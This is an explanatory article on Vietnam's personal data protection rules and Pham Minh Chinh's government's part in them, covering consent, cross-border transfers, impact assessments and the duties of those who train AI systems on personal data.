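# Pham Minh Chinh's government and Vietnam's personal data rules in the age of AI

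## How did Vietnam come to have these rules, and what was Pham Minh Chinh's part in them?

Vietnam has had general rules on personal data, meaning information that identifies a person or helps to identify one, only since July 2023. The first set was the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 13/2023/ND-CP personal data protection* (2023), or Decree 13. On 26 June 2025 parliament passed a statute to replace it, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025), or the 2025 Law. That law took effect on 1 January 2026 together with a decree that fills in its details, the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 356/2025/ND-CP implementation of Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025), or Decree 356. The rules bind banks, hospitals, employers, social networks and organisations that use people's data in AI systems.

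All three texts date from the premiership of Pham Minh Chinh, which ran from 5 April 2021 until Le Minh Hung succeeded him on 7 April 2026. Chinh spent much of his earlier career as an intelligence officer in the Ministry of Public Security, which runs Vietnam's police and internal security, and was briefly a deputy minister there. That ministry drafted the data rules and now enforces them. Chinh gave it the task, chaired some of the meetings and signed plans before and after the legislation, but he signed neither decree, and the chairman of the National Assembly signed the law.

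### The position before 2023

The older rules were scattered across many texts, and counts of them differ. In *Vietnam's Personal Data Protection Decree*, the attorney Hille puts the number of laws and regulations at 19. The Ministry of Public Security later counted 69: the constitution, four codes, 39 laws, an ordinance, 19 decrees and five lesser texts. Its figure appears in *Tài liệu tuyên truyền về dự án Luật Bảo vệ dữ liệu*, a briefing on the 2025 bill from the Khánh Hòa provincial police. The ministry was arguing for a new law and had reason to count generously, and its total seems to include Decree 13 itself. Still, the complaint that the rules were scattered is fair. Some laws covered "personal information", others "private information" or "digital information", and none defined personal data until Decree 13.

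Meanwhile, people's data was leaked and sold. The Khánh Hòa Police briefing lists some of the larger cases: the internet company VNG exposed more than 163 million customer accounts, and hackers posted the details of 411,000 members of Vietnam Airlines' loyalty scheme. Prosecutors had to treat the trade in data as one of two older offences, violating the privacy of correspondence or misusing information on computer networks. Neither offence defined buying or selling personal data, so cases involving several middlemen were hard to prove.

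Chinh inherited the project, as the ministry published a first draft of a decree on 9 February 2021, two months before he took office. According to Hille, the draft provided for a separate data protection commission and fines of up to 5% of revenue, neither of which was in the final decree. The government first planned for the decree to take effect in December 2021, according to the Asia Society, a non-profit that studies the region, but the project ran late under Chinh.

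### Why a decree came before a law

The government can adopt a decree quickly because it doesn't need a vote in the National Assembly, but any law or code prevails over a decree where the two conflict. *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime* (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum analysis, suggests that this weakness was perhaps why Chinh "announced" in January 2022 that the government's ultimate goal was a full law. Hille also writes that the government aimed to have a law in 2024, and traces that goal to the same document.

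As prime minister, Chinh signed *Decision No. 06/QD-TTg 2022 the application of data on population* (2022), or Decision 06, on 6 January 2022. It mainly covers the national population database, identity cards with chips, and VNeID, the state's identity app. Among dozens of tasks, Chinh gave the Ministry of Public Security until May 2022 to submit a decree on personal data. For a personal data law, he set only the task of "studying, advising and proposing", with 2024 as the date, which falls short of a promise to enact one. The bill he singled out in the decision's objectives for 2023 to 2025 was a revised law on citizen identification.

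The rest of Decision 06 helps to explain why it covered data protection. Chinh described population data as an important resource for the state to manage centrally. He told ministries to connect their databases to the national one, asked the Ministry of Finance to set charges for using it, and directed the Ministry of Public Security to invest more in collecting biometric data. A programme of that size needed some rules about personal data, and the decree was one of the legal measures listed in the decision. Chinh planned for a decree soon and a law later, and they came in that order.

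Two months later, the ministry received a firmer instruction. In March 2022, PwC (2022) reported, the government approved the main contents of the draft decree and made the ministry responsible for developing a law as well. It also told the ministry to consult the Standing Committee, which acts for the National Assembly between sessions. On 7 February 2023, according to the legal information site LawNet, the government assigned the public security minister, with Chinh's authorisation, to put the draft to the committee on the government's behalf. The committee agreed, and the government issued Decree 13 on 17 April 2023, eleven months after Chinh's deadline. The government had the formal power to act alone, but it made sure it had parliamentary backing first.

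It had a constitutional reason for that care. Under the 2013 constitution, only a law may limit citizens' rights, yet Article 17 of Decree 13 let organisations use personal data without consent in certain cases, including some work by state agencies. According to the Khánh Hòa Police briefing, the committee's agreement did not fully settle the matter, and these exceptions needed a law. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins (2024) notes that the Assembly had already discussed in 2022 and 2023 whether a decree without a law behind it was legal. This looks like a stronger motive for legislating than the decree's low rank, which mattered only where another law conflicted with the decree. The constitutional doubt applied directly to the provisions that let the state use data without consent.

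### From the decree to the 2025 Law

The ministry announced on 29 February 2024 that it was developing the law, according to the business publication Vietnam Briefing. Chinh chaired the cabinet session that discussed the proposal on 23 September, and the ministry opened a consultation on its draft the next day, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Personal Data Protection including cybersecurity regulation was adopted*. On 2 October the government formally agreed that a law was necessary. The Standing Committee then scheduled the bill for debate in the Assembly in May 2025 and a vote that October.

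The vote came four months early because the Ministry of Public Security asked for it. According to the ministry's *Minster Luong Tam Quang explains Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025), the minister, General Luong Tam Quang, called the law urgent in the debate on 24 May and said that his ministry had recommended passing it in one session instead of two. VietNamNet reported that many deputies backed him, but others wanted changes. A summary of group discussions in the National Assembly of Vietnam records two opinions in favour of naming more fields in the bill, including AI, with a warning about the risk of supplying AI with personal data.

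The bill also lost 29 articles and two chapters, leaving 39 articles in the final text, VietNamNet reported. VOV's *National Assembly passes Law on Personal Data Protection* (2025) reported that 433 of the 435 deputies taking part voted for it on 26 June 2025. Such margins are not unusual in Vietnam (all 484 deputies present had voted for Chinh as prime minister in July 2021), so the cuts are probably better evidence of the Assembly's influence than the vote, although the ministry may have made some of them itself.

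Shivhare and colleagues give two reasons why the law was drafted relatively quickly, in about sixteen months. It kept most of Decree 13, and it left many of the details to the government. The government issued those details in Decree 356 on 31 December 2025, one day before businesses had to comply.

### Who signed the texts, and what Chinh said

The official copies show who took formal responsibility at each step.

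| Text | Who proposed or drafted it | Signatory | Date | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 06 | Minister of Public Security | Pham Minh Chinh, prime minister | 6 January 2022 | 6 January 2022 |
| Decree 13 | Minister of Public Security | Tran Luu Quang, deputy prime minister | 17 April 2023 | 1 July 2023 |
| 2025 Law | Ministry of Public Security | Tran Thanh Man, chairman of the National Assembly | 26 June 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
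| Decree 356 | Minister of Public Security | Nguyen Hoa Binh, deputy prime minister | 31 December 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

To Lam was the minister for the first two texts. He held the post from 2016 until May 2024 and became general secretary of the Communist Party that August. He was in charge when the ministry published its 2021 draft, proposed Decree 13 and began work on the law. Decision 06 and Decree 13 refer to the minister by office only, so it is hard to say how much of the drafting he directed himself. His successors worked under a party that he now led, and one of them, Quang, took the bill through the Assembly. In December 2024 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, adopted Resolution 57 on science, innovation and digital transformation. The Khánh Hòa Police briefing cites that resolution as part of the law's political basis, including its instruction to lawmakers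 to give up the habit of banning whatever the state cannot manage.

Chinh's documented role was mostly to advance the programme as head of government. Besides Decision 06 and the September 2024 meeting, on 29 November 2025 he signed Decision 2623, which *Implementation plan for Personal Data Protection Law issued* (Mộc, 2025) describes as a plan dividing the work of carrying out the law among ministries and provinces. He also headed the National Steering Committee on Data, which coordinates the state's databases, with Quang as his standing deputy.

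Chinh said little about personal data in particular. *PM highlights legal frameworks in growth, innovation during gov't meeting* (2024), Việt Nam News' account of the September session, attributes the discussion of data subjects' rights and protective measures to "government officials". The remarks it credits to Chinh are about law-making in general. He called for keeping the existing rules that still work, listening to experts, and not turning civil and economic disputes into criminal cases.

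He said far more about data as an economic resource. The Hanoi Times reported that, at a meeting with the Ministry of Public Security on 1 November 2025, he called data a strategic resource, much of it dormant, and urged the creation of a national exchange where organisations could share and trade it. His fullest remarks came on 12 January 2026, at the first meeting of the data committee. Việt Nam News' *PM Phạm Minh Chính chairs first meeting of National Steering Committee* (2026) reports that he wanted accurate, shared databases to support AI development and help the economy grow by at least 10% a year. He also called for "sovereign AI with Vietnamese characteristics", built with Vietnamese-language material on culture, history and law.

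In a list of priorities at that meeting, Chinh asked officials to balance the openness of data with "personal data protection and national security". According to *Data security must be strategic priority to protect data*, a report from the state radio's international service, VOVWORLD, he also ranked data security among the state's strategic priorities because the records of more than 100 million people depend on it. In these remarks he treated protection as a matter of security and a condition for growth, and neither report has him discussing consent or what a person may demand of a company.

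VietNamNet headlined its report of the May 2025 debate with the argument of Chinh's public security minister, Quang, that personal data is a human right and not merchandise. That view is in tension with Chinh's motto of January 2026, "Data as an asset". The rules reconcile the two through de-identification, which means changing or removing information until it no longer identifies anyone. Under Decree 356, sellers must de-identify personal data before trading it on an exchange, and under the 2025 Law the result no longer counts as personal data. This approach depends heavily on whether de-identified data can be traced back to people in practice. The law bans attempts to do so, except where other laws allow it.

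### The people, the data and the regulator

The 2025 Law keeps the roles from Decree 13. The data subject is the person the data describe. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles them on the controller's behalf under a contract. If a hospital decides to keep patient records and pays a cloud company to store them, the hospital is the controller and the cloud company is the processor. Vietnam adds a category, the "controlling and processing party", for organisations that do both jobs. Hille doubts that it helps, since companies that work in several countries must already follow the simpler division used elsewhere.

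The law divides personal data into basic and sensitive data, defines both in general terms, and leaves the government to list what belongs to each. Basic data are the ordinary facts that people give out in daily dealings, such as a name, date of birth, address or phone number. Sensitive data are closely tied to privacy, and organisations must guard them more strictly. The sensitive list in Decree 356 covers health, biometric data, political and religious views, location, bank transactions, images of identity cards, and data that track what people do on social networks and other online services. Decree 13 had classed a person's history of online activity as basic, so the reclassification is a considerable change for any company whose business depends on tracking its users' behaviour.

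The definition of personal data has also widened. Decree 13 tied it to the "electronic environment", while the 2025 Law covers digital data "or information in other forms". The ministry had argued for this change by citing paper medical files, which hospitals often kept carelessly and insurance companies had obtained to set premiums.

The Ministry of Public Security supervises all this, except for matters that belong to the Ministry of National Defence. Other ministries and the provinces are responsible for their own fields. Decree 13 gave enforcement to the Ministry of Public Security's department for cybersecurity and high-tech crime, known as A05, instead of the commission in the 2021 draft. The same ministry runs the state's electronic identification system and led most of the database work in Decision 06, so the regulator is also one of the country's largest users of personal data. Le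 Minh Hung's government has since added detailed fines through Decree 330 of August 2026. Later that month it took up further bills on data security and electronic identification, Đại biểu Nhân dân reported.

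## When may an organisation use personal data, and when may it send them abroad?

An organisation in Vietnam normally needs a person's consent to use their data. If it sends the data abroad, it must usually also file a report on the transfer with the Ministry of Public Security. Both requirements date from Decree 13. The 2025 Law kept them but changed many of the details, mostly in favour of organisations.

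### Consent

Under Article 9 of the National Assembly's 2025 Law, consent is valid only if the person gives it voluntarily and knows what type of data the organisation will use and why, who the controller is, and what rights and obligations data subjects have. Article 11 of the government's Decree 13 was much the same, except that people had to know every organisation allowed to process the data. Decree 13 also required controllers to notify people before processing began, with details such as the method, the possible harm and the start and end dates. Neither the 2025 Law nor Decree 356 repeats that duty, although people keep a general right to be informed.

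Each purpose needs its own consent. Decree 13 already let people choose among listed purposes, and Article 9 now also stops a controller from making consent to one purpose depend on consent to others. A shop that asks for a phone number to arrange a delivery may ask separately to use it for advertising, but it may not require the customer to agree to both. Silence does not count as consent under either text.

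Article 6 of Decree 356, also translated as the Government of Vietnam's *Decree Elaborating on Certain Articles and Implementation Measures* (2025), lets people consent in writing, in a recorded phone call, by text message or email, or through a website or app, as long as the organisation can verify that they agreed, when, and to what. In a dispute the controller must prove the consent, as Decree 13 already required. Decree 356 adds an explicit duty to store a record of the consent, and it bans default consent and misleading instructions. Trinh had already concluded in *New Decree on Protection of Personal Data in Vietnam* that pre-ticked boxes might not count as consent under Decree 13, so the ban confirms a likely reading of the old rule. For sensitive data, the controller must still tell people that the data are sensitive.

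The rules on children's data became looser. Decree 13 required a parent's consent for almost any use of a child's data, as well as the child's own consent from the age of seven, and organisations had to check ages first. Under Article 24 of the 2025 Law, a parent or other legal representative acts for the child, and the child's own consent is needed only to publish or disclose details of the child's private life. Organisations no longer have a duty to check ages.

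Some fields have stricter rules. Under Article 27, lenders need consent to score a person's credit. Under Article 28, advertisers must tell customers what they will send, how, and how often before asking them to agree. Article 26 bars hospitals from passing records to insurers unless the patient asks in writing or one of the law's general exceptions applies. The ministry had complained about this practice when it argued for the law.

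Under Article 39, consent that people gave under Decree 13 remains valid for processing already under way, so organisations did not have to ask for it again in January 2026.

### Use without consent

Article 19 of the 2025 Law allows an organisation to use personal data without consent in five cases:

- to protect someone in an emergency, or to defend rights and interests against an act that infringes them;
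- to respond to emergencies and security threats, or to prevent crime and other violations;
- to serve the work of state agencies under the laws for their field;
- to perform an agreement with the data subject;
- in other cases that a law provides for.

For businesses, the agreement is probably the most useful of these. Article 17 of Decree 13 mentioned only the data subject's contractual obligations, which on a literal reading covered a customer's debt to a shop but perhaps not the shop's duty to deliver. Article 19 covers performance of the whole agreement, but still not uses of data that are unnecessary for that performance.

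The exceptions for the state are broad. Article 11 lets Communist Party and state agencies analyse and combine personal data they have collected or received, for purposes that include leadership and economic development. Decree 13 limited its security exception to state agencies, but the one in Article 19 does not specify who may rely on it. A private company might therefore try to use it, though the words "in accordance with law" probably limit how far it could go. The constitutional objection to Decree 13's version no longer applies, because these exceptions are now in a law rather than a decree.

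For businesses, the main gap in Vietnam's rules is the lack of a "legitimate interests" ground for using data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the usual yardstick for such laws, lets an organisation use data without consent for its legitimate interests, unless the person's interests or rights outweigh them. Trinh noted that Decree 13 had no such ground, and Shivhare and colleagues find the same of the 2025 Law.

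Article 19 does allow an organisation, in limited cases, to use data to protect its own or someone else's legitimate interests. The use must be necessary and respond to an act that infringes those interests, and the organisation must prove that the case applies. A bank tracing a fraud could probably rely on this, but a retailer that wants to study its customers' habits could not, because nobody has infringed its rights. A company that wants the data to train an AI system would face the same difficulty.

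An organisation that relies on any of these exceptions must supervise its own use of the data, a duty that had no equivalent in Decree 13. Article 19 requires written procedures, regular risk assessments, periodic checks and a way for people to complain.

Transferring data to another organisation also needs a legal basis. Article 17 of the 2025 Law allows it in cases such as consent, a merger, or a controller's use of a processor. Both Decree 13 and the 2025 Law ban the sale of personal data unless another law permits it, but Article 17 adds that a lawful transfer is not a sale even if money changes hands. This could have greatly weakened the ban, but Article 7 of Decree 356 limits the effect. If someone charges a fee for a transfer that rests on consent or goes to a processor or third party, the data subject must explicitly agree to each transfer, knowing its purpose and recipient.

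### Withdrawal and deletion

People can withdraw consent in writing, including electronically, and the controller must pass the request on to its processors. Under Article 10 of the 2025 Law, as under Decree 13, withdrawal does not affect what the organisation had already done with the data. Withdrawal has no effect where the organisation relies on an Article 19 exception.

Decree 13 gave controllers 72 hours to act on most requests but set no deadline for stopping processing after consent was withdrawn. Under Article 5 of Decree 356, the controller must now reply within 2 working days and then has longer to act.

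| Request | Decree 13 | Decree 356 | If a processor or third party must act | One extension of up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw consent | No fixed limit | 15 days | 20 days | 15 days |
| Restrict or object to processing | 72 hours | 15 days | 20 days | 15 days |
| Correct data | As soon as possible | 10 days | 15 days | 10 days |
| Delete data | 72 hours | 20 days | 30 days | 20 days |

A controller that uses its extension can therefore take 40 days to delete someone's data, or 50 if a processor holds them. It must give the reason for an extension and show that the extra time is necessary. The time limit for requests for a copy of one's data, which was also 72 hours, is now 10 days.

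The grounds for requesting and refusing deletion changed as well. Decree 13 let people request deletion in listed situations, such as when they had withdrawn consent or the organisation no longer needed the data. It also let organisations refuse in listed situations, such as when the data were already lawfully public or served research or statistics. Article 14 of the 2025 Law drops both lists. A person need only ask and accept any resulting risk or damage, but the controller can refuse if an Article 19 exception applies or if the request breaches the general principles in Article 4. Those principles require people to honour their contracts and not to obstruct the controller's legal rights. Because they are vague, a reluctant company has plenty of room to argue that a request breaches them.

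Controllers must delete data, even without a request, once they have fulfilled the purpose or the legal storage period has ended. Employers must also delete the data of unsuccessful applicants unless the two sides agree otherwise, and the data of departing staff unless an agreement or a law provides otherwise.

### The processing impact assessment

Even with valid consent, a controller must prepare a processing impact assessment and submit it to the ministry within 60 days of starting to use personal data, under Article 21 of the 2025 Law. According to Article 19 of Decree 356, the file describes the purposes, the types of data, how the data move between the parties, how the controller obtains consent and when it deletes the data. It also describes security measures, assesses the risks, and includes the controller's internal policies and its contracts with the other parties.

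The ministry has 15 days to decide whether the file meets the requirements, and can give the organisation 30 days to correct it before considering a penalty. Decree 13 gave controllers the same 60-day deadline but set no time limit for the ministry's review. One assessment now covers an organisation's whole period of operation, subject to updates. Files the ministry received under Decree 13 remain valid.

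The GDPR requires an assessment only where processing is likely to create a high risk for people, as Trinh pointed out when criticising the burden of Decree 13. The 2025 Law still has no such threshold. It relieves state agencies and many small firms of the requirement, but an ordinary company must file an assessment even if its processing is routine.

### What counts as sending data abroad

Article 20 of the 2025 Law covers three kinds of cross-border transfer: moving data stored in Vietnam to a storage system abroad, passing data from someone in Vietnam to a recipient abroad, and using a platform outside Vietnam to process data collected in the country. A clinic in Hanoi would make a transfer by backing up its patient records on a server in Singapore, emailing them to a laboratory in Seoul, or entering them into an online tool that runs on a foreign platform. The third kind also includes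 processing by overseas companies, so a foreign app can make a transfer by handling its Vietnamese users' data on its usual platform.

Decree 13 already covered processing on foreign systems, but its definition of a transfer included only Vietnamese citizens' data. Article 20 defines transfers by where an organisation stored or collected the data, so they can also include the records of a foreigner living in Vietnam.

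Article 17 of Decree 356 may go further than the law. It includes moving data to "cloud computing services of foreign service providers" without mentioning where the servers are, so read literally it could cover a foreign company's data centre in Vietnam. The law refers only to storage outside the country. Because the law prevails over the decree, the narrower reading looks better, though a cautious company may well file anyway.

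### The transfer impact assessment

An organisation that makes such a transfer must prepare a transfer impact assessment and send it to the ministry within 60 days of the first transfer. The assessment includes much of what goes into the processing file, and also covers the recipient's systems, its procedures for passing the data on, and the protection it provides. The organisation must also attach a contract or similar document that binds both sides. The ministry again has 15 days to reach a result and can allow 30 days for corrections.

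A company can start sending data abroad before the ministry has approved its file. If it files on the last permitted day, it could have been sending data for 75 days before the ministry has to give its result. If the file fails and the company does not correct it, the immediate consequence under Article 18 of Decree 356 is a possible fine, and the transfers do not automatically stop. Firms that sell personal data processing as a service, however, need satisfactory results on their files to obtain a licence.

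As with the processing file, one assessment covers the organisation's whole period of operation. The organisation must update the file at the six-month mark if it has added purposes or changed the parties involved. It must do so within 10 days if it reorganises, changes its data protection provider or enters a new line of business that involves personal data. The ministry may routinely inspect transfers once a year, with 15 days' notice, and may make extra inspections without notice if it suspects a violation or learns of a leak.

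The ministry's power to halt transfers has narrowed. Under Decree 13 it could halt them if someone used the data against national interests and security, if the organisation failed to complete or update its file, or if citizens' data leaked. Article 20 of the 2025 Law allows a halt only for harm to national defence or security, and Decree 356 adds breaches of the data rules that may cause such harm. A leak or an incomplete or outdated file therefore no longer justifies a halt by itself, although national security is a flexible idea and the same ministry decides what threatens it.

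The enacted Article 20 does not test whether the receiving country gives "adequate protection", though some summaries of the law mention such a test. The confusion may come from Decree 356, which requires an assessment of the organisation receiving the data, or from the GDPR, under which the European Commission can approve a country's level of protection. The GDPR also allows transfers with other safeguards, such as standard contract clauses. Vietnam has only the assessment. Shivhare and colleagues call its approach state-supervised and tightly controlled, which describes the supervision well, but the formal barriers are fairly low. The destination country needs no approval, and a company prepares the same file whether that country has strong privacy laws or none.

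### Who does not have to file

Decree 13 had no exemptions from the transfer assessment. Article 20 of the 2025 Law exempts state agencies, people who send their own data abroad, and organisations that store their employees' data in the cloud. Article 17 of Decree 356 adds several more:

- journalism and communication activities;
- data that someone has already made public lawfully;
- emergencies that threaten life, health or property;
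- management of staff across borders under labour rules and collective agreements;
- data needed to conclude a contract, or for procedures such as cross-border transport, payments, hotel bookings and visa applications.

The scope of the contract exemption is unclear. If "contract conclusion" stands on its own, the exemption could cover almost any business that signs up customers from abroad. If the phrase applies only to transport, payments and the other listed activities, the exemption is much narrower. Even on the broad reading, it would not clearly cover what a company does with the data after the customer has signed.

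Under Article 38 of the 2025 Law, small enterprises and start-ups may choose whether to carry out the processing assessment, update their files and appoint data protection staff until the end of 2030. Household businesses and microenterprises are exempt from these duties indefinitely. Decree 13 had given new small and medium-sized firms only a two-year exemption from appointing such staff.

Shivhare and colleagues take this exemption to include the transfer assessment. The law's text does not support this reading, because Article 38 names Articles 21, 22 and 33.2 but not Article 20. A small firm that sends data abroad still seems to need a transfer file, though oddly it need not keep that file up to date, since Article 22 governs updates to both kinds of file.

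Many small firms will not qualify for the exemption, which excludes those that provide data processing services, handle sensitive data directly, or have processed the data of 100,000 people. Under Decree 356 the 100,000 count is cumulative, so a shop that gains 20,000 customers a year reaches it in five years. Shivhare and colleagues consider this threshold low for a country of 101 million people. The sensitive-data exclusion may matter more, because location data is sensitive and an app that records it is excluded from its first user.

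### Local storage

Some companies must keep data in Vietnam even when they are allowed to send them abroad. This separate duty came from Decree 53 of 2022, which implemented the 2018 Cybersecurity Law. A new Cybersecurity Law, passed in December 2025, replaced the 2018 law on 1 July 2026 (law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Vietnam's new Cybersecurity Law to come into effect 1 July 2026*, 2026) but kept the storage requirement.

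The detailed rules are now in the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026), issued on 19 August. An earlier draft also contained provisions on state control of cross-border transfers, but the ministry had removed them by April, according to *Vietnam retains strict data localization rules in new draft cybersecurity decree* (2026), a report by the regulatory news service MLex.

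Under Article 19 of Decree 333, domestic companies must store their users' personal information in Vietnam, along with account names, times of use, credit card details, email addresses, recent IP addresses and phone numbers. Decree 53 also covered users' friends and groups, which the new list leaves out. The article does not forbid keeping another copy abroad, so a domestic company can meet the storage rule and still transfer data under the 2025 Law.

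For foreign companies, local data storage is in effect a penalty for not cooperating with the police. The requirement applies only if a company works in a listed field, such as e-commerce, online payment or social networks, and someone has used its service to break the cybersecurity law. The ministry must also have asked for the company's cooperation three times within six months without full compliance. The minister can then order the company to store the data in Vietnam and open a branch or representative office there within 12 months. The data must be stored for at least 24 months.

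### The Data Law and the new Data Security Law

The Data Law, which the National Assembly passed in November 2024, covers all digital data. It has separate transfer rules for "important" and "core" data, which the government lists and which carry extra duties to protect national security. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) dates those lists to 1 July 2025. Some personal data can fall into these categories, which raised the prospect of two assessments for one transfer.

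Article 5 of the 2025 Law removes most of this overlap. Organisations that carry out the assessments it requires do not have to do similar ones under other data laws. Shivhare and colleagues thought that draft rules under the Data Law still left this uncertain. Article 42 of Decree 356 appears to settle the question. It amends the decree that implements the Data Law, so that important or core data that are also personal need only the personal data assessments.

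That arrangement may not last long. MLex (2026) reported in July on a draft Data Security Law that would ban exports of core data and require the Ministry of Public Security's approval for transfers of important data and "large-scale personal data". According to the ministry's notes on the draft, *Bản so sánh thuyết minh chi tiết* (2026), the 2025 Law would cover the processing of personal data, but the new law would cover cross-border transfers. *Vietnam's proposed data security law sparks overlap concerns* (Dinh, 2026) reports that companies and others objected during the consultation that this duplicated existing rules.

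In early November the draft Data Security Law still required prior approval for higher-risk data, according to Viet Nam News' *NA to scrutinise laws on data security, e-identification and authentication* (2026). The Assembly passed four national security laws on 20 November, Báo Ảnh Việt Nam's *Kỳ họp thứ 2, Quốc hội khóa XVI* (2026) reported. The Data Security Law was almost certainly one of them, because VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026) described it as a new law four days later. If the approval rule survived into the final text, organisations will need the ministry's permission before they send personal data abroad on a large scale, and only smaller transfers can still be filed afterwards.

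## What do the rules require of those who train or run AI systems?

Organisations in Vietnam may train AI systems on personal data, but they need consent or another legal basis, as they do for any other use. Their main extra duties are to sort AI processing by risk, tell people about automated processing and let them opt out. These duties come from Article 30 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's 2025 Law and Articles 9 and 10 of the Government of Vietnam's *Decree No. 356/2025/ND-CP* (2025). A separate AI Law, in force since March 2026, adds further duties.

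### The AI provisions in the data rules

Article 30 covers AI together with big data, blockchain, virtual worlds and cloud computing. Organisations in all these fields must use personal data for the correct purpose and only as far as necessary, build protection into their systems, and control who can access the data. For AI, they must also sort their processing by risk level and choose safeguards to match. The article bans using or developing such systems with personal data to harm national security, public order, or other people's lives, health, honour, dignity or property.

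Processing must also be consistent with "Vietnamese ethical standards and cultural traditions", which neither the law nor Decree 356 defines. The AI penalties in the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026), or Decree 330, include no fine for breaching them. The phrase may therefore matter mostly as a guide to how officials interpret the other duties.

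Article 10 of Decree 356 confirms that organisations may use personal data to research and develop AI systems if they comply with the data rules. This permission adds little, because a developer still needs consent or one of the exceptions in Article 19 of the law.

The same article protects what AI systems infer about people. If a shop's system works out from a named customer's purchases that she is pregnant, the shop must protect that conclusion as personal data, even though she never told the shop.

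Article 10 also requires controllers to tell people about automated processing of their data, explain how the algorithm works and how it affects their rights and interests, and offer a way to opt out. The comparable right in the GDPR covers only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 10 has no such limit, so read literally it applies even to a program that sorts customers' emails. It also leaves open whether a company must provide a human instead when someone opts out, or may stop serving that person.

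Organisations must check once a year that their AI systems comply with the data rules. People may correct, anonymise or delete their "identification profiles", including on platforms that store a history of their behaviour.

Many AI developers will also have duties under Article 9, on big data. The article applies to large-scale, continuous processing that draws on several sources and can analyse behaviour, predict trends or classify users. Organisations that process data this way must require at least two proofs of identity from anyone who accesses the data, monitor access continuously and train their staff. They must normally encrypt and anonymise the data before passing them on.

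### An invented example: training on chat logs

Suppose an online furniture shop in Da Nang has an ordinary plan to train a model that answers customers' questions. It will use two years of saved chats between its customers and staff, and train the model on servers in Singapore that it rents from a foreign cloud company.

The shop would probably need fresh consent. Each purpose needs its own consent, and although the 2025 Law doesn't specify that training is a separate purpose from answering a question, that is the natural reading, since a customer who asked about a late sofa gains nothing from the training. Consent given under Decree 13 remains valid only for processing already under way, so it is unlikely to cover a new training project.

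The rules are less clear about how precisely the shop must describe the purpose. *Embracing A New Era* (2023), a commentary on Decree 13 by the law firm Herman, Henry & Dominic, asks whether "research and development" would be enough, or whether a company would have to mention models that predict people's behaviour. The 2025 Law calls for "specific and clear purposes" but gives no sample wording. A separate tick box that mentions training a customer service model would be much safer than a line about improving services.

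The contract exception covers using a customer's messages to deliver the sofa or settle a complaint. The shop could add a term saying it will improve its chatbot with customers' messages, but the argument that training then performs the agreement looks weak, because any company could avoid the rule on separate consent in the same way. Decree 330 also penalises using the exceptions beyond what is necessary. The argument is stronger where learning from the customer is the service itself, as with a paid assistant that adapts to its owner's writing.

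Some of the logs will almost certainly contain sensitive data, since customers type in bank card details or mention a bad back when asking about a mattress. Decree 356 also lists as sensitive data "monitoring behavior and activities" in online services. This could be read to include an ordinary chat, and would more clearly include a log that also records which pages the customer viewed. If the data are sensitive, the shop must tell customers so when it asks for consent, and restrict access to the logs. It also loses the small-firm exemption from the processing impact assessment.

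The shop must file a transfer assessment because it is moving customer data to servers abroad, and the exemption for cloud storage covers only employees' data. Under Article 12 of Decree 356, its contract with the cloud company must require compliance with Vietnamese data law and set out each side's role and the security measures. If the cloud company also wanted to train its own models on the chats, it would be using the data for its own purpose, and would probably become a controller that needed its own legal basis.

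De-identifying the logs would remove most of these problems. The law no longer treats de-identified data as personal, so the shop could train on the logs without consent and send them abroad without an assessment. It would have to de-identify them in Vietnam, before uploading them. De-identification is itself processing and needs a legal basis, but Article 14 probably supplies one. It provides for "deletion, destruction, and de-identification" once an organisation has fulfilled its purpose, so after settling a customer's question the shop could arguably make a de-identified copy and delete the original.

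The standard is strict, however, because the new data must not even "help identify" anyone. Software can remove names and phone numbers quite reliably, but a customer who mentions her job, her street and the date of her wedding is still easy to find. Decree 356 also uses the term "anonymisation" for a weaker measure, storing the identifying details separately from the rest. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation and still treats the result as personal data. The Vietnamese rules don't directly address whether the result is personal data, but it seems to be, because the shop could put the two parts back together.

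### Collecting public web data

Getting consent is harder for a developer who wants text from the public web than for the shop, which knows its customers and can ask them. In Europe such developers commonly rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. Vietnam has no general equivalent, and Article 19 of the 2025 Law contains no exception for data that are already public. Article 11 requires consent before collection unless another rule provides otherwise, and nobody can get consent from everyone named on millions of web pages. Filtering out personal data before training may not help, because collecting the data already counts as processing.

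Some provisions are more permissive. Article 16 requires published personal data to "facilitate access, exploitation, and use" by others. Article 11 lets private organisations analyse and combine data from sources that are "lawfully permitted for processing", and a developer could argue that these include lawful public pages. Article 32 allows people to record public events, such as conferences and sports matches, without consent. This may help someone building a speech model, although they must normally tell those present and keep to the original purpose. Decree 356 exempts lawfully published data from the transfer assessment.

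None of this is a general permission. Article 16 ties each publication to a specific purpose and makes publishers responsible for preventing unauthorised copying as far as they can. An exemption from filing also does not remove the requirement for consent. The strict reading therefore looks stronger, though it would make most large-scale web collection unlawful and would be hard to reconcile with Chinh's call for AI built on Vietnamese-language material.

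On paper, developers face considerable risk. Under Decree 330, the fine for using technical means to collect data unlawfully rises to VND 500–800 million when it involves basic data on 5,000 people or more. A web crawler would reach 5,000 people almost immediately. The law also covers foreign organisations, including developers, that are directly involved in processing Vietnamese citizens' data.

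### Is a trained model personal data?

Under Decree 13, lawyers already disagreed about whether a model built from personal data is itself personal data. According to Herman, Henry & Dominic, some argued that it is not, because a model contains only general patterns and identifies nobody. Others argued that it is, which would mean a company had to notify people and get their consent before using the model.

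Decree 356 requires protection for inferences that can identify someone, and it lets people have their identification profiles deleted. An online shop's record of what a particular customer tends to buy would probably be such a profile. Article 10 does not mention the model itself, meaning the numbers a system learns in training.

The definitions in the 2025 Law help a little more. They exclude de-identified data derived from personal data, so origin alone can't be the test. That undermines the second view as the law firm reported it. But whether a model contains personal data probably depends on the model, because language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data. If the furniture shop's model can be made to produce a customer's real phone number, it is hard to argue that the model contains no personal data.

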